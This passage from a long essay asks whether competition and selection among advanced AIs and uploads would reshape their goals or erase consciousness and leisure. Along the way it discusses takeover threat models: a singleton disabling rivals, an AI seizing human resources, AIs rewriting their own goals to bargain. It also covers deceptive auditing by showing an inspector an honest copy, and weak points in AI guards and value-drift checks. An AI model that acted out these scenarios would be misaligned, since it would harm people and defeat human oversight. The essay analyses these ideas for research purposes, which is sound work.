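Wanting intelligence for its own sake can also be wasteful. An agent that wants intelligence only as a means stops improving it when the next improvement would use more resources than it brings in. The sea squirt is an extreme example. An agent that wants intelligence for its own sake continues past that point, and in a competition for resources the excess is an overhead, much like a pile of paperclips. The argument from overhead therefore counts against Land's final goal as well as against paperclips.

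Bostrom notes that if part of a goal takes a lot of storage or processing and will almost never affect a decision, an agent has an instrumental reason to delete that part. This puts pressure on complicated goals. "Make paperclips" is a short instruction, while a full account of what humans care about might be very long. If the pressure is noticeable, it could affect humane goals more than the silly ones the essay refers to.

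To its credit, the essay lists findings that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary inherited goals and don't drift towards gaining more options in general.
- In complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets.
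- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle parochial goals, either in humans or in AIs.
- A single dominant power locks in a simple goal before selection can act on it, which lumpenspace thinks is possible but harder than it sounds.

One commenter had trouble making the thesis concrete enough to bet on, and the list only partly helps. An AI whose goal shifted from paperclips to staples would fail the very demanding standard of perfect preservation, but the shift would be no evidence for Land. Most of the findings concern whether goals change, while Land's claim is about what they change into. A better test would have self-modifying agents with many different goals, some of them patient, compete for the same resources, and check whether the winners' goals became more alike. It should then remove the competition and observe the winners, because only that would distinguish agents that wanted resources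 for their own sake from agents that were waiting to pursue other goals.

### Small, fast and simple

Land and lumpenspace assume that the winners of a long competition will be highly intelligent. A commenter on the essay doubted this and pointed to ants, which are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings well. Simple software could be even more successful. If small programs can copy themselves using very few resources and take useful parts from competitors, huge numbers of varied, quickly changing programs might outcompete a few very clever agents.

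Copying speed can outweigh skill. Suppose a sophisticated AI makes 10,000 copies of itself every day, while a simple program doubles every hour. After one day, the simple program has become 2²⁴ programs, or almost 17 million. If both need the same computers, the simple programs will fill most of them first.

In reply, lumpenspace said that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is a fair point about direct conflict, since an intelligent agent can find a weakness that all the small programs share, or switch off the computers they run on. But humans haven't got rid of ants, and have failed to get rid of many pests they want to eliminate. Intelligence seems more useful for controlling large resources than for removing every small competitor.

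Simple programs and intelligent agents would likely both last, as surface and bottom feeders do in the same lake. Most survivors might then be simple, while intelligent agents might hold most of the resources. Some of the simple programs would hardly count as minds, so survival could select against intelligence rather than for any particular kind of it.

### Goals that move without converging

Jessica Taylor, a writer on AI alignment, takes a middle position that she calls the obliqueness thesis. She argues that an agent's values can't be neatly separated from the beliefs that improve as it gets smarter. Some of what we call values depends on the agent's concepts, how it is built, and the shortcuts it takes because its computing power is limited, so when these change, some of its values change too. According to lumpenspace, who builds on the thesis, Land goes further than Taylor by claiming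 that the changes have a direction.

A person whose main aim is to please the ghosts of their ancestors can't go on as before if they stop believing in ghosts, even if no one has argued them out of the aim itself. They might decide to honour the family's memory, look after living relatives, or give up the aim altogether. Better knowledge forces a change without determining which one. Bostrom mentions the same problem for machines, which may need to carry a goal over from an old way of describing the world to a new one.

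A machine's goals could also shift because its parts develop unevenly. Suppose one part scores possible futures by a simple rule, while other parts learn to plan and propose actions. The learning parts might develop their own habits and preferences and steer the machine in ways the scorer can't detect. The scoring rule would remain, but it would no longer explain much of the machine's behavior.

Of the three views on what happens to goals as minds improve, Taylor's seems the best supported. It fits the human evidence, where goals changed a great deal without settling on one thing, and it doesn't require an unexplained pull towards intelligence. But it is the least helpful for forecasting, because if goals change in ways that depend on where they started and how the mind is built, we would need to know both to predict where they end up.

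Agents may also change their goals on purpose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AI could gain from doing so if others can at least partly observe what it wants. Suppose a paperclip maker promises to share a planet with a rival. The rival may not trust the promise, since breaking it would mean more paperclips. If the paperclip maker rewrites itself to value keeping promises for their own sake, and lets the rival check, both can benefit from the deal, so changing its goal was the best way to serve its original one.

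Miller and colleagues imagine thousands of superintelligences competing so intensely that each can always gain a small advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal. If every bargain replaced 1% of whatever remained, less than 1% of the original would be left after 500 bargains. An agent that foresaw this might refuse the first bargain, but if refusing meant destruction, that wouldn't save its goal. Goals could then converge through negotiation, without any accident like those Berglas describes. They would converge on whatever made an agent a good partner or a frightening enemy, which could be quite different from a love of intelligence.

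### Could a mind without a self last?

Murray Shanahan has imagined an AI that lacks a basic habit of human thought, dividing the world into a self and everything else. Selection seems likely to eliminate such a mind, because it would have no self to preserve.

An AI without a self might still have goals. Bostrom argues that for software, keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than keeping the self. A program that can move between computers and copy itself exactly has little reason to care about any particular copy. If programs swap memories and skills, he suggests, it may be more natural to follow a goal through time than an individual. An AI without a self could protect whatever machinery was likely to achieve its goal, including the machinery it was running on. It would have to know which computers and robot arms responded to its commands, but that is ordinary knowledge of the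 world, like a driver's knowledge of how wide the car is.

A mind that lost its self would be in more danger if it also lost all concern for the future, because it would then have no reason to object to being switched off. Even so, it could last as long as others found it useful and kept copying it. Wheat has no self either, and it covers a large part of the world's farmland because people sow it every year.

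If nobody looked after it, an AI with neither a self nor any goals would need defences that worked even though it had no reason to protect itself. These could be as simple as a routine that repairs damaged files and keeps spare copies in several places. Plants do something similar when they seal their wounds and scatter their seeds. A rival that could plan might still find a way around such defences.

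## Would competition remove consciousness, leisure and kindness?

Even if selection doesn't change the final goals of patient agents, it might remove much of what people value in a mind. An agent can postpone making paperclips until a race is over, but it is harder to see how a mind could postpone being conscious, or being kind to those it deals with during the race. Whether such traits last depends on whether they help a mind compete, hinder it, or make no difference.

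In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that because evolution has produced consciousness, language and rising living standards, it will probably go on leading to good things. The name comes from Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that everything is for the best.

Bostrom replies that past progress may have been luck, since only planets where life succeeded have anyone to look back on it. He puts more weight on the reply that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the conditions that favoured it may not continue. He considers a scenario in which no sudden disaster occurs and civilisation keeps getting richer and more sophisticated, but the things people care about disappear. Bostrom doesn't predict this, but he sees no strong reason for or against expecting it by default.

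### Cheap copies and low incomes

A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men do. Bostrom takes this as a sign that human desires are not adapted to present conditions. Given enough time, selection would favour people who want more children. The Hutterites, a religious sect that rejects birth control, already average nine children per woman. But human reproduction is slow, and average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations.

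Minds on computers could multiply much faster. An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, made from a very detailed scan, and each copy would be an adult from the start. Suppose that uploads doubled in number every month and the economy doubled every year. After a year, 4,096 times as many uploads would share twice the output, so average income would fall to 1/2,048 of its original level. Unless something else limited copying, uploads would multiply until each one's earnings barely covered its running costs. Settling space would not help for long, because even at the speed of light the resources within reach grow only as a power of the elapsed time, while unrestrained copying grows the population exponentially.

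Small inefficiencies then determine who survives. If a full day's work earns 2% more than an upload's running costs, an upload that spends 5% of the day on music earns only 0.95 × 1.02, or about 97%, of its costs. It must give up music or shut down. An upload with savings or land could keep playing for longer, so the result depends on who owns what as well as how fast minds can copy themselves.

### Minds taken apart

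In Bostrom's first scenario, engineers learn to isolate parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because a specialist module does it more cheaply. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to run its life. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, so uploads that hire modules outcompete them.

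Eventually there might be no human-like minds left, only modules and vast networks of modules. Bostrom compares the networks to corporations and states, which we don't usually consider conscious even though they contain conscious people. If the modules aren't conscious either, this society could be far more capable than ours with nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom doesn't object to machines as such, but he thinks the absence of consciousness would make this society worthless.

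The scenario assumes that splitting minds up is efficient. Bostrom admits that the best arrangement might be a roughly human-sized mind, because a mathematics module may work well only with a language module fitted to it. A specialist that does a sum in one second instead of three saves no time if explaining the sum to it takes four. Faster connections and common standards would shorten the explanation, but nobody knows by how much.

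Bostrom's scenario also assumes that consciousness depends on *how* a brain does its work, and that some other design could do the same work without consciousness, using no more resources. Selection acts on what a mind does and the resources it uses, so it can preserve consciousness only if consciousness helps the mind compete or comes with something that does. If a useful ability requires consciousness, competition will keep consciousness wherever that ability gives a net advantage. If every sufficiently capable system is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness, and the networks of modules may be conscious too.

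A commenter on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* suggests that consciousness evolved because it was adaptive, so something similar might well be useful to an AI. That is a reasonable guess, but the evolution of consciousness is evidence at most that it was useful to animals with neurons. Feathers were useful to the ancestors of birds, but aircraft fly without them. Bostrom points out that human-type minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology, and that engineers who can copy modules at will and link distant minds at high speed face different constraints.

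If a conscious and an unconscious design did equally good work at equal cost, selection would favor neither. Whether consciousness survived might then depend on which design some early and successful company happened to use.

### All work and no play

In the second scenario, the workers may still be conscious, but the fittest way of life is endless drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, love, games and art exist because the desires behind them helped our ancestors reproduce. Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that they will give future minds a similar advantage.

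The scenario has to assume that leisure has no competitive use, or that something cheaper can replace it. One obvious use is rest. If breaks that take up 5% of the day raise hourly output by 6%, an upload that takes them produces 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007 times as much as one that never stops, so selection favours the breaks. But an employer might find it cheaper to save a copy of a well-rested worker and restart that copy every morning.

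Leisure might also survive as display. Only a fit peacock can carry the burden of its tail, so the tail signals fitness to peahens, and people may joke, dance and write poetry partly for similar reasons. Bostrom doubts that this will preserve such activities. Many displays serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they can reproduce by copying. Future auditors might also be able to inspect a mind directly instead of relying on displays, much as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. Some displays also have little value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

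Direct inspection replaces display only if uploads can't easily cheat the inspection. An upload could show the auditor an honest copy of itself and send a different one to work. If auditors couldn't prevent this, displays that use up resources might stay useful, but wasting electricity could serve as well as playing the violin.

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that stay conscious and keep such interests. Their rivals might take all their resources, or they might remain as numerous as before while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom thinks the second outcome would be a disaster too, because the rivals would use up resources that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. That depends on whether the rivals also create wealth that eudaemonic agents can share, and he accepts that robots without feelings could leave them better off in this way.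 For example, if the economy grew a hundredfold and eudaemonic agents held a tenth of it, they would have ten times the wealth of the entire original economy.

### The race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) works out what selection would favour among colonists spreading through space. In the model, a "seed" lands at an oasis such as a star, grows into a colony, and launches more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that the expansion has gone on for a long time. He also assumes nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever gets there first.

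The colonists at the front will then be those who sustain the highest average speed, including stops. A colony that stays longer at an oasis can launch more seeds, but it loses time. Suppose each colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, so it founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A is 2, some colonies could launch fewer seeds slightly earlier, and their descendants would still multiply while pulling ahead of everyone else. This continues until N/A falls to 1. At that point each frontier colony has one successor on average, and growth at the oases only replaces the seeds lost between them.

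So many losses make tough seeds extremely valuable. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip, a seed with half the risk of destruction per light-year has a one-in-a-million chance, because halving a constant risk changes the chance of survival to its square root. Colonists would spend up to a million times as many resources on such a seed.

A frontier colony that devoted many resources to art would have to launch fewer seeds or launch them later, and would fall behind. Hanson compares the colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and moves on, leaving the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His model doesn't include consciousness, so the fastest colonists may or may not be conscious.

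Hanson assumes that colonists who fall behind keep their frontier ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build lasting civilisations. Shulman's patient Eudaimonians would also keep their preferences, but they might fill the regions behind the frontier with happy people. Hanson leaves property rights, coordination among colonies and drift in preferences for later work.

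The effect of selection also depends on the length of each trip. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so pass through many generations, which gives selection time to work. If they stop every ten light-years, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes 10,000 generations. Settlers who sent a probe directly to each destination would need only one generation, and their values would matter far more than selection along the way.

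Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. If they compete without coordinating, an observer can predict much of their behaviour from physical limits and selection, as biologists do with animals. Predicting the behaviour of descendants who coordinate well also requires knowing what they want.

### Alexander's general argument

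Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" puts the argument in a general form. Agents competing for one thing discover that they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the others die out. Once all the survivors have given it up, doing so no longer gives any of them an advantage over the rest, and the thing they valued is gone.

Alexander imagines rats that arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to search for food then loses fewer members than the others in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. All the rats might prefer to live as they did before, but any group that went back to making art would starve first.

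He thinks the world isn't like this already because of spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need to satisfy customers, workers and voters. A coffee grower will lose customers or workers if the coffee or the working conditions get too bad. But these restraints fail if the grower finds a pesticide that secretly makes customers ill, or buys a robot that picks coffee. Technology can also overcome physical limits and let populations grow until no resources are spare. Coordination would then be the only restraint left. Bostrom likewise concludes that only global coordination could reliably protect eudaemonic agents if selection worked against them.

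The argument applies only to values that put their holders at a net disadvantage. It gives no reason to expect honesty to disappear where honest traders attract more business, for instance. It also holds only if competition is so intense that competitors with even a small disadvantage don't survive.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that niceness can win if people are, say, only 95% selfish. Small contributions can indeed be enough. If a thousand fish farmers who share a lake each give up 5% of their income, they might be able to pay inspectors to catch anyone who pollutes it. But uploads with a 2% margin could not afford to give 5% voluntarily, and those who refused would outlast those who contributed, so the uploads would need a way to make everyone pay.

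### Does intelligence bring cooperation?

Waser (2008) takes a much more hopeful view in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*. According to Goertzel's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Waser holds that friendly AI is essentially inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. Waser cites evidence from evolution and human history, and the economic argument that agents do better by cooperating. Getting along with a community would then be an instrumental goal, much like self-preservation.

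In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) reach the opposite conclusion. They consider whether a superintelligence might treat people well because doing so benefits it, because it has a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. They don't think we can rely on any of these without deliberate design. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) reports from a talk by Fox that benevolence benefits an agent when others can monitor, punish and reward it. Humans may be unable to do that to a superintelligence.

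Both sides could be partly right. Very intelligent agents might cooperate closely with one another and have no use for humans, just as people form complex societies and still drain ponds without considering the frogs that live there.

The history of life provides a larger case for cooperation. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of a 2025 book, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas builds on the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's list of eight major transitions. In a major transition, things that used to reproduce separately join into a larger whole that can reproduce only as a unit, the parts specialise, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. Single cells became animals and plants, and solitary insects became colonies. Agüera y Arcas adds industrial society, in which people came to depend on engines, and argues that AI is the next such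 merger, a partnership between humans and machines.

These mergers show that selection can favour cooperation on an enormous scale. But the older, more independent forms mostly survived alongside the new ones, as bacteria did, so cooperators do not necessarily replace everyone else. Cooperation also needs policing. Omohundro's slides for *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009) pair each level of organisation with a danger and a remedy. For example, bodies risk cancer and have immune systems, while societies risk crime and have police and courts.

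Merger may not protect what people value in the parts, either. A liver cell cooperates almost perfectly with the rest of the body, but it can't live alone. Agüera y Arcas compares city dwellers to such cells, because they are too specialised to survive alone, and he warns that this dependency makes them vulnerable. A weapon that destroyed electronics would not have been a catastrophe for the United States in 1924, when only half of households had electricity, but today it would cause mass death. The modules in Bostrom's first scenario also specialise, depend on one another and cooperate very well. Consciousness disappears in that scenario through symbiosis, so evidence that evolution favours symbiosis is not evidence against the scenario.

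### When honesty pays

Cooperation can last without kindness if agents expect to meet again. Suppose two traders each earn 3 per round by dealing honestly. A trader who cheats earns 5 once, but the other then refuses to trade, and the cheater earns 1 per round after that. Cheating gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so honesty earns more if the traders expect more than one further round on average.

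A gap in power weakens the stronger trader's incentive to be honest. If it can earn 2.9 alone, losing its partner reduces its earnings by only 0.1 per round, so it benefits from honesty only if it expects more than 20 further rounds. If it can seize the weaker trader's resources and earn 4 per round with them, it has no incentive to stay honest, however many rounds remain.

Trade can benefit both partners even when one is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or 100 songs, and a person can make one chip or two songs. If the person sells two songs for a chip and a half, each side is half a chip better off than if it had made everything itself. But if the person's land and energy could run another copy of the AI, taking them would bring the AI 100 chips an hour. An AI that cared only about chips would take them unless doing so would lose it more chips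 than it gained.

The strong sometimes have reasons to treat the weak well. A ruler who expects to tax the same farmers for decades gains by leaving them enough seed for next year, and has to treat them better still if they can move to a neighbouring country. But both reasons depend on the farmers being hard to replace, and a ruler who can copy a better worker at will doesn't need the existing ones.

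Copying also makes cheats harder to punish. A program that can return under a new name after each fraud earns 5 in every round, since each new partner takes it for a stranger. Partners can remove the gain by demanding a deposit above 2, if they notice the fraud and can keep the money. Exact copies may trust one another easily because they can compare code, but copies that cooperate perfectly among themselves could be a ruthless opponent for everyone else.

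Bostrom describes one way eudaemonic agents might survive even an open war against more efficient rivals. Any agent with something to offer could join a mixed alliance, so the war need not divide eudaemonic agents from the rest. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it, some eudaemonic agents might bargain for good terms before the fighting ended. If their side won, the deal would protect them permanently, even if none of their allies cared about them.

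## Could a powerful mind or coalition stop selection?

Selection needs competitors. If one mind or coalition became strong enough to prevent serious competition, it could decide which other minds anyone makes or copies, and selection might never have time to affect which goals last. This possibility is the main reason to doubt that competition will shape the minds of the far future.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls such an arrangement a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. The people in a singleton could have aims as varied as those of citizens in a liberal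 democracy, and if a machine enforced only a few background rules, they might hardly notice it. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. He also expects better surveillance and lie detection to help, although cryptography could make central control harder. The historical trend is fairly weak evidence, because competition with outsiders may have driven many of these mergers, and there would be no outsiders at the last one.

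### Changing which minds are fit

Bostrom describes two scenarios in which competition would by default remove consciousness and leisure. He sees only two remedies, which are to prevent the fitter but unwanted kinds of mind from appearing or to change conditions so that they are no longer fitter.

Bostrom doubts that prevention can work alone. Some people alive today would probably copy themselves as often as possible if they could, and happily give up leisure to do it. Minds with the same desire could also appear as existing minds grow, learn and exchange parts. Preventing that might require banning experimentation, which he considers undesirable in itself.

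The second remedy changes the fitness function, which relates a mind's traits to how well it multiplies. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban, because efficient but unconscious minds could be useful. Suppose the unconscious minds' wealth grows by 3% a year and that of eudaemonic agents by 1%. If each group owns half of the wealth, a yearly tax of 1% on the first group's wealth pays for a subsidy of 1% to the second, and both grow by 2%. If the first group owns nine-tenths, a tax of only 0.2% pays for a subsidy of 1.8%, and both grow by 2.8%.

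Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on voluntary spending to preserve eudaemonic agents. More efficient minds might rob them or capture their governments. Eudaemonic agents might also change, or have descendants who don't share their tastes. Even if everyone wanted such agents to exist in the distant future, each person would prefer someone else to pay.

A single country could impose the tax, but it would grow more slowly than an untaxed neighbour. In the example with equal shares, it keeps growing by 2% a year, while the neighbour's growth approaches 3% as the efficient minds take over there. A neighbour that started at the same size and grew by 3% throughout would be about 130 times as large after 500 years. Selection among countries would then undo what the tax had achieved within one of them. Bostrom adds that countries might foresee this and abandon the tax long before another country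 overtook them. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Bostrom counts so many arrangements as singletons. Even a moral code could be one if it spread everywhere and its followers favoured one another enough to make everybody comply. The claim therefore comes close to meaning that only coordination can solve a problem caused by a lack of coordination. The conclusion also depends on whether a faster-growing country can take what a slower one already has. If defence is much easier than attack, the slower country could keep its way of life, though its share of the world's wealth would shrink.

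Like any breeder, a singleton can also be fooled, and its subsidies would then favour minds that only seem to be conscious and have hobbies. Bostrom notes that when one country stagnates, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants or set a better example. A singleton would have no neighbours to correct its mistakes in these ways.

### Exact copying

A singleton might also try to remove the variation that selection acts on. If every copy of a mind has the same version of a trait, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, however fast the copies multiply.

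Computers can check copies with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, even a slight change to the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. The machine making a copy compares the copy's fingerprint with the original's and discards the copy if they differ.

A 256-bit fingerprint can take 2^256 values, or about 10^77. An accidentally altered copy therefore has about one chance in 10^77 of passing the check. Suppose a civilisation makes 10^60 copies, and, to take the worst case, every one of them contains an accidental change. The expected number that pass unnoticed is

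10^60 / 2^256 ≈ 10^−17

Making that many copies would take about three billion years if computers around each of a trillion trillion stars made ten billion billion copies a second. The chance that even one altered copy would get through is about one in a hundred million billion.

Encryption can provide a second defence. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* reports that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, suggested encrypting the instructions of self-copying machines so that changing one bit would scramble all the instructions. An error that escaped the check would then almost certainly produce a broken machine rather than a working variant.

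The calculation assumes that each machine carries out the check. A machine with a faulty checker could approve bad copies, and those copies could inherit the fault. A singleton could have several other machines check each copy, but its safety would then depend on how often all the checkers failed at once, which is surely more often than the hash calculation suggests.

### Changes that a fingerprint cannot catch

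A fingerprint shows only whether two files are the same. If a mind deliberately improves itself, its file changes, and the old fingerprint can't be used to check whether the new version has the same goals. The mind could record a new fingerprint and copy the new version perfectly from then on, including any mistakes.

Bostrom suggests that an upload could make a copy of itself before such a change and give the copy authority to reverse it. This could work well for small changes, but after a large one the copy would have to judge a mind that may understand things the copy does not and may be good at persuading it.

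A file can also change in meaning even when it is copied exactly, as in the paperclip maker's translation problem. Once minds can split, merge and share memories, two machines with the same instruction to protect "people" may disagree about whether deleting one of a thousand identical uploads harms anyone.

Learning is probably the most common source of differences. Suppose a singleton sends identical copies of a mind to two distant colonies, and one learns that trading works while the other learns that raiding works. If each colony makes new minds by copying its current ones, the new minds inherit these lessons, and selection can act on the difference. The singleton could require every new mind to start from the original file, but each would then have to relearn whatever its predecessors had learned. It could instead approve certain lessons and add them to the file, but it would then face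 the problem of judging deliberate changes again.

### Could goals stay fixed for millions of years?

Lock-in is a state in which some goals or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. *What is lock in* describes the philosopher William MacAskill's example of the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when many philosophies competed in ancient China. One of them, Confucianism, later became the official doctrine and largely remained so until the early twentieth century. But the doctrine changed even though its texts survived, because scholars who memorised the same classics reinterpreted them heavily.

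Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make much longer lock-in technically feasible. They think AI-run institutions could preserve a detailed record of almost any set of values and pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The argument relies on digital error correction and on storing the record in many places, so no local disaster can destroy it. The record could include whole minds. If a question came up that the founders had never considered, the institution could start a fresh copy of a founder's mind and ask it. The institution could also compare its AI workers with earlier versions and replace any whose values had drifted.

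The argument requires that designers first learn how to make AIs that faithfully pursue a chosen goal. The institution must also be able to defeat any challenger, which might be possible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and arm it. The argument also assumes that no outside force, such as a stronger alien civilisation, overpowers the institution. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will or should choose it.

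Consulting the founders would only partly help with changes of meaning. A founder might need years of study to understand a question about some new kind of mind, and those years could change the founder's values. If the founder relied on a summary instead, whoever wrote it could influence the answer.

The institution would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. With a 1% chance of collapse per century, it has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. A 90% chance of lasting a million years requires an annual risk of about one in ten million. These figures assume a constant risk, but Bostrom proposes that a singleton keep raising its safety standards as technology improves. If the risk started at 1% in the first century and halved in every later one, the total risk over all time would be less than 2%. The case for lock-in is therefore much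 stronger if the institution can learn from near-failures without changing its goals.

Redundancy protects best against independent errors. If every guard is a copy with the same hidden flaw, comparing them won't reveal it. An argument that corrupts one may also corrupt the rest, so even a million identical guards could all fail on the same day. An institution could avoid this by using guards of different designs, but that would bring back some of the variation it was trying to remove.

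### Keeping a share without ruling

Selection on goals might also stop without a singleton, if groups with different goals grew equally fast. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examines this possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, starting from an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an AI with goals that humans don't share controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans form 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the total.

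The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever strategy an AI uses to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a comparable strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the group can decide later what to use the influence for. The name comes from game theory. In a game such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

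Shulman's patient colonists are a special case because they copy their rivals' expansion and postpone everything else. If every group did this, goals would have no effect on growth, and competition could continue forever without selecting among goals.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Many of them, as *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out, make influence easier to gain for some goals than for others:

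- People can more easily train AIs, and build institutions, to pursue goals whose success is easy to check. Profit is easier to check than whether people's lives are going well.
- Groups can coordinate more easily around simple goals.
- Some groups need living humans to work out what they ultimately want, so they have to keep those humans safe. An AI that already knows what it wants has no such burden.
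- If human opinion still matters, it helps to have values that are easy to argue for.

Threats cause a different problem. Taylor treats influence as a fixed total to divide, but a group can also threaten to destroy things. A group that cares about people can copy a group that doesn't by building the same bomb, but it may be unable to threaten convincingly to use it, because its values forbid carrying out the threat.

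People may also not try to stop selection. In the comments on his post, Christiano worries that some will hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems a good idea at the time. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that humans may not understand a rival's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. An AI that respects its user's mistakes would then do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano replied that the AI should act on what its user would want after reflection, such as staying in control of a company and its profits, and that it need not limit itself to the user's plans. That helps only if AIs can reliably work out what their users would want after reflection.

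The damage from a failure depends on whether it happens once or continues. Christiano expects a group that cares less about the distant future to suffer a one-time loss. If humans start with 90% of all resources and lose half of theirs once, they still have about 82% of what remains. If their resources grow 1% more slowly than their rivals' in every period, their share falls to about 6% after 500 periods. Most of the failures on Christiano's list could be of either kind, and nobody has measured how large they would be.

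If failures continued, selection would favour some goals over others, but not the love of intelligence that Land predicts. The favoured goals would be simple, easy to check, independent of living humans and compatible with ruthless threats, a description that fits making paperclips fairly well.

### Does a sole ruler still face selection?

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace calls lock-in the strongest objection to the view that competition favours intelligence as a final goal. A mind with a "dumb" goal needs to win only once if it can then disable everyone else. In reply, lumpenspace argues that the winner could not stop improving, because it would still need intelligence to watch for new dangers, repair itself, manage a solar system, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully model.

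Ruling may well be that difficult, but that doesn't bring back natural selection, because a sole ruler isn't part of a population in which cleverer rulers leave more successors. It has a reason to become more intelligent whether it wants paperclips or happy people. A ruler that neglected its defences might fall, and selection could then resume among its rivals. So a lasting singleton would probably have to be competent, but it could keep its original goal.

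Lumpenspace also finds it contradictory to imagine a ruler reflective enough to conquer the world but unable to notice that its goal is an accident of training. But the ruler could notice this and not care. Many people know that parental love evolved because it helped spread genes, and they love their children anyway.

A better argument is that real neural networks are messy physical systems whose goals may drift even if nobody wants them to. Drift would be a serious problem for lock-in. But competition doesn't determine the direction in which a single mind drifts, so drift gives no particular reason to expect that mind to end up valuing intelligence.

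Rivalry among a singleton's parts can bring back selection in the strict sense. Suppose a ruling machine has a thousand departments, each of which uses its budget to run copies of its own staff. If staff in one department tend to exaggerate threats, and this makes its budget grow 1% faster each year, then after 500 years that budget will be about 145 times as large as that of an honest department that started with the same budget. Lewontin's three conditions then hold inside the singleton.

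The ruler can limit this without making the departments identical. If it reset all budgets to their proper size every ten years, the advantage would never exceed about 10%. The resets would have to be independent of the departments, because if exaggeration also persuaded the officials doing them, the advantage would keep growing. A singleton meant to last for millions of years would have to control its parts far better than an animal's body controls cancer.

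Distance makes control harder. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A ruler would hear about a distant rebellion long after it began, and its response would take at least as long to arrive. If some colonies changed, they could multiply for thousands of years before anyone interfered. Without such changes, the delay wouldn't create selection, since the colonies would stay loyal and identical however slowly they communicated.

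Bostrom regards this as a technical problem. He suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that their descendants must share that desire. The singleton could also postpone settling distant space until it knew how to do this reliably. The method would need to be very reliable, because if the singleton settled ten billion star systems and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of rebelling, about ten would rebel. A rebel colony surrounded by loyal ones might not spread far, but one at the frontier could have empty space ahead of it, and Hanson's race could begin there.

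Other civilisations could bring back selection too, if they competed for the same resources, kept different goals and expanded at different rates. By definition, a civilisation with independent rivals within reach is not a singleton. But a contest among a few enormous civilisations might end after one round, which could eliminate some goals and would leave little time for new ones to evolve. Bostrom notes that several singletons could exist too far apart ever to affect one another. The only selection among them would then be that some last longer than others, as happens with stars, without any of them reproducing.

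A ruler might start preparing for aliens long before meeting any, even if none existed. A civilisation that had never had a rival could therefore look like the product of fierce competition.

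## What selects AI systems today, and what has it produced?

Developers, customers and ordinary users all affect which AI systems spread today, and none of them decides alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection pressures among seven factors that could make groups of AI agents dangerous. These pressures include selection by training and by the people who deploy and use the agents.

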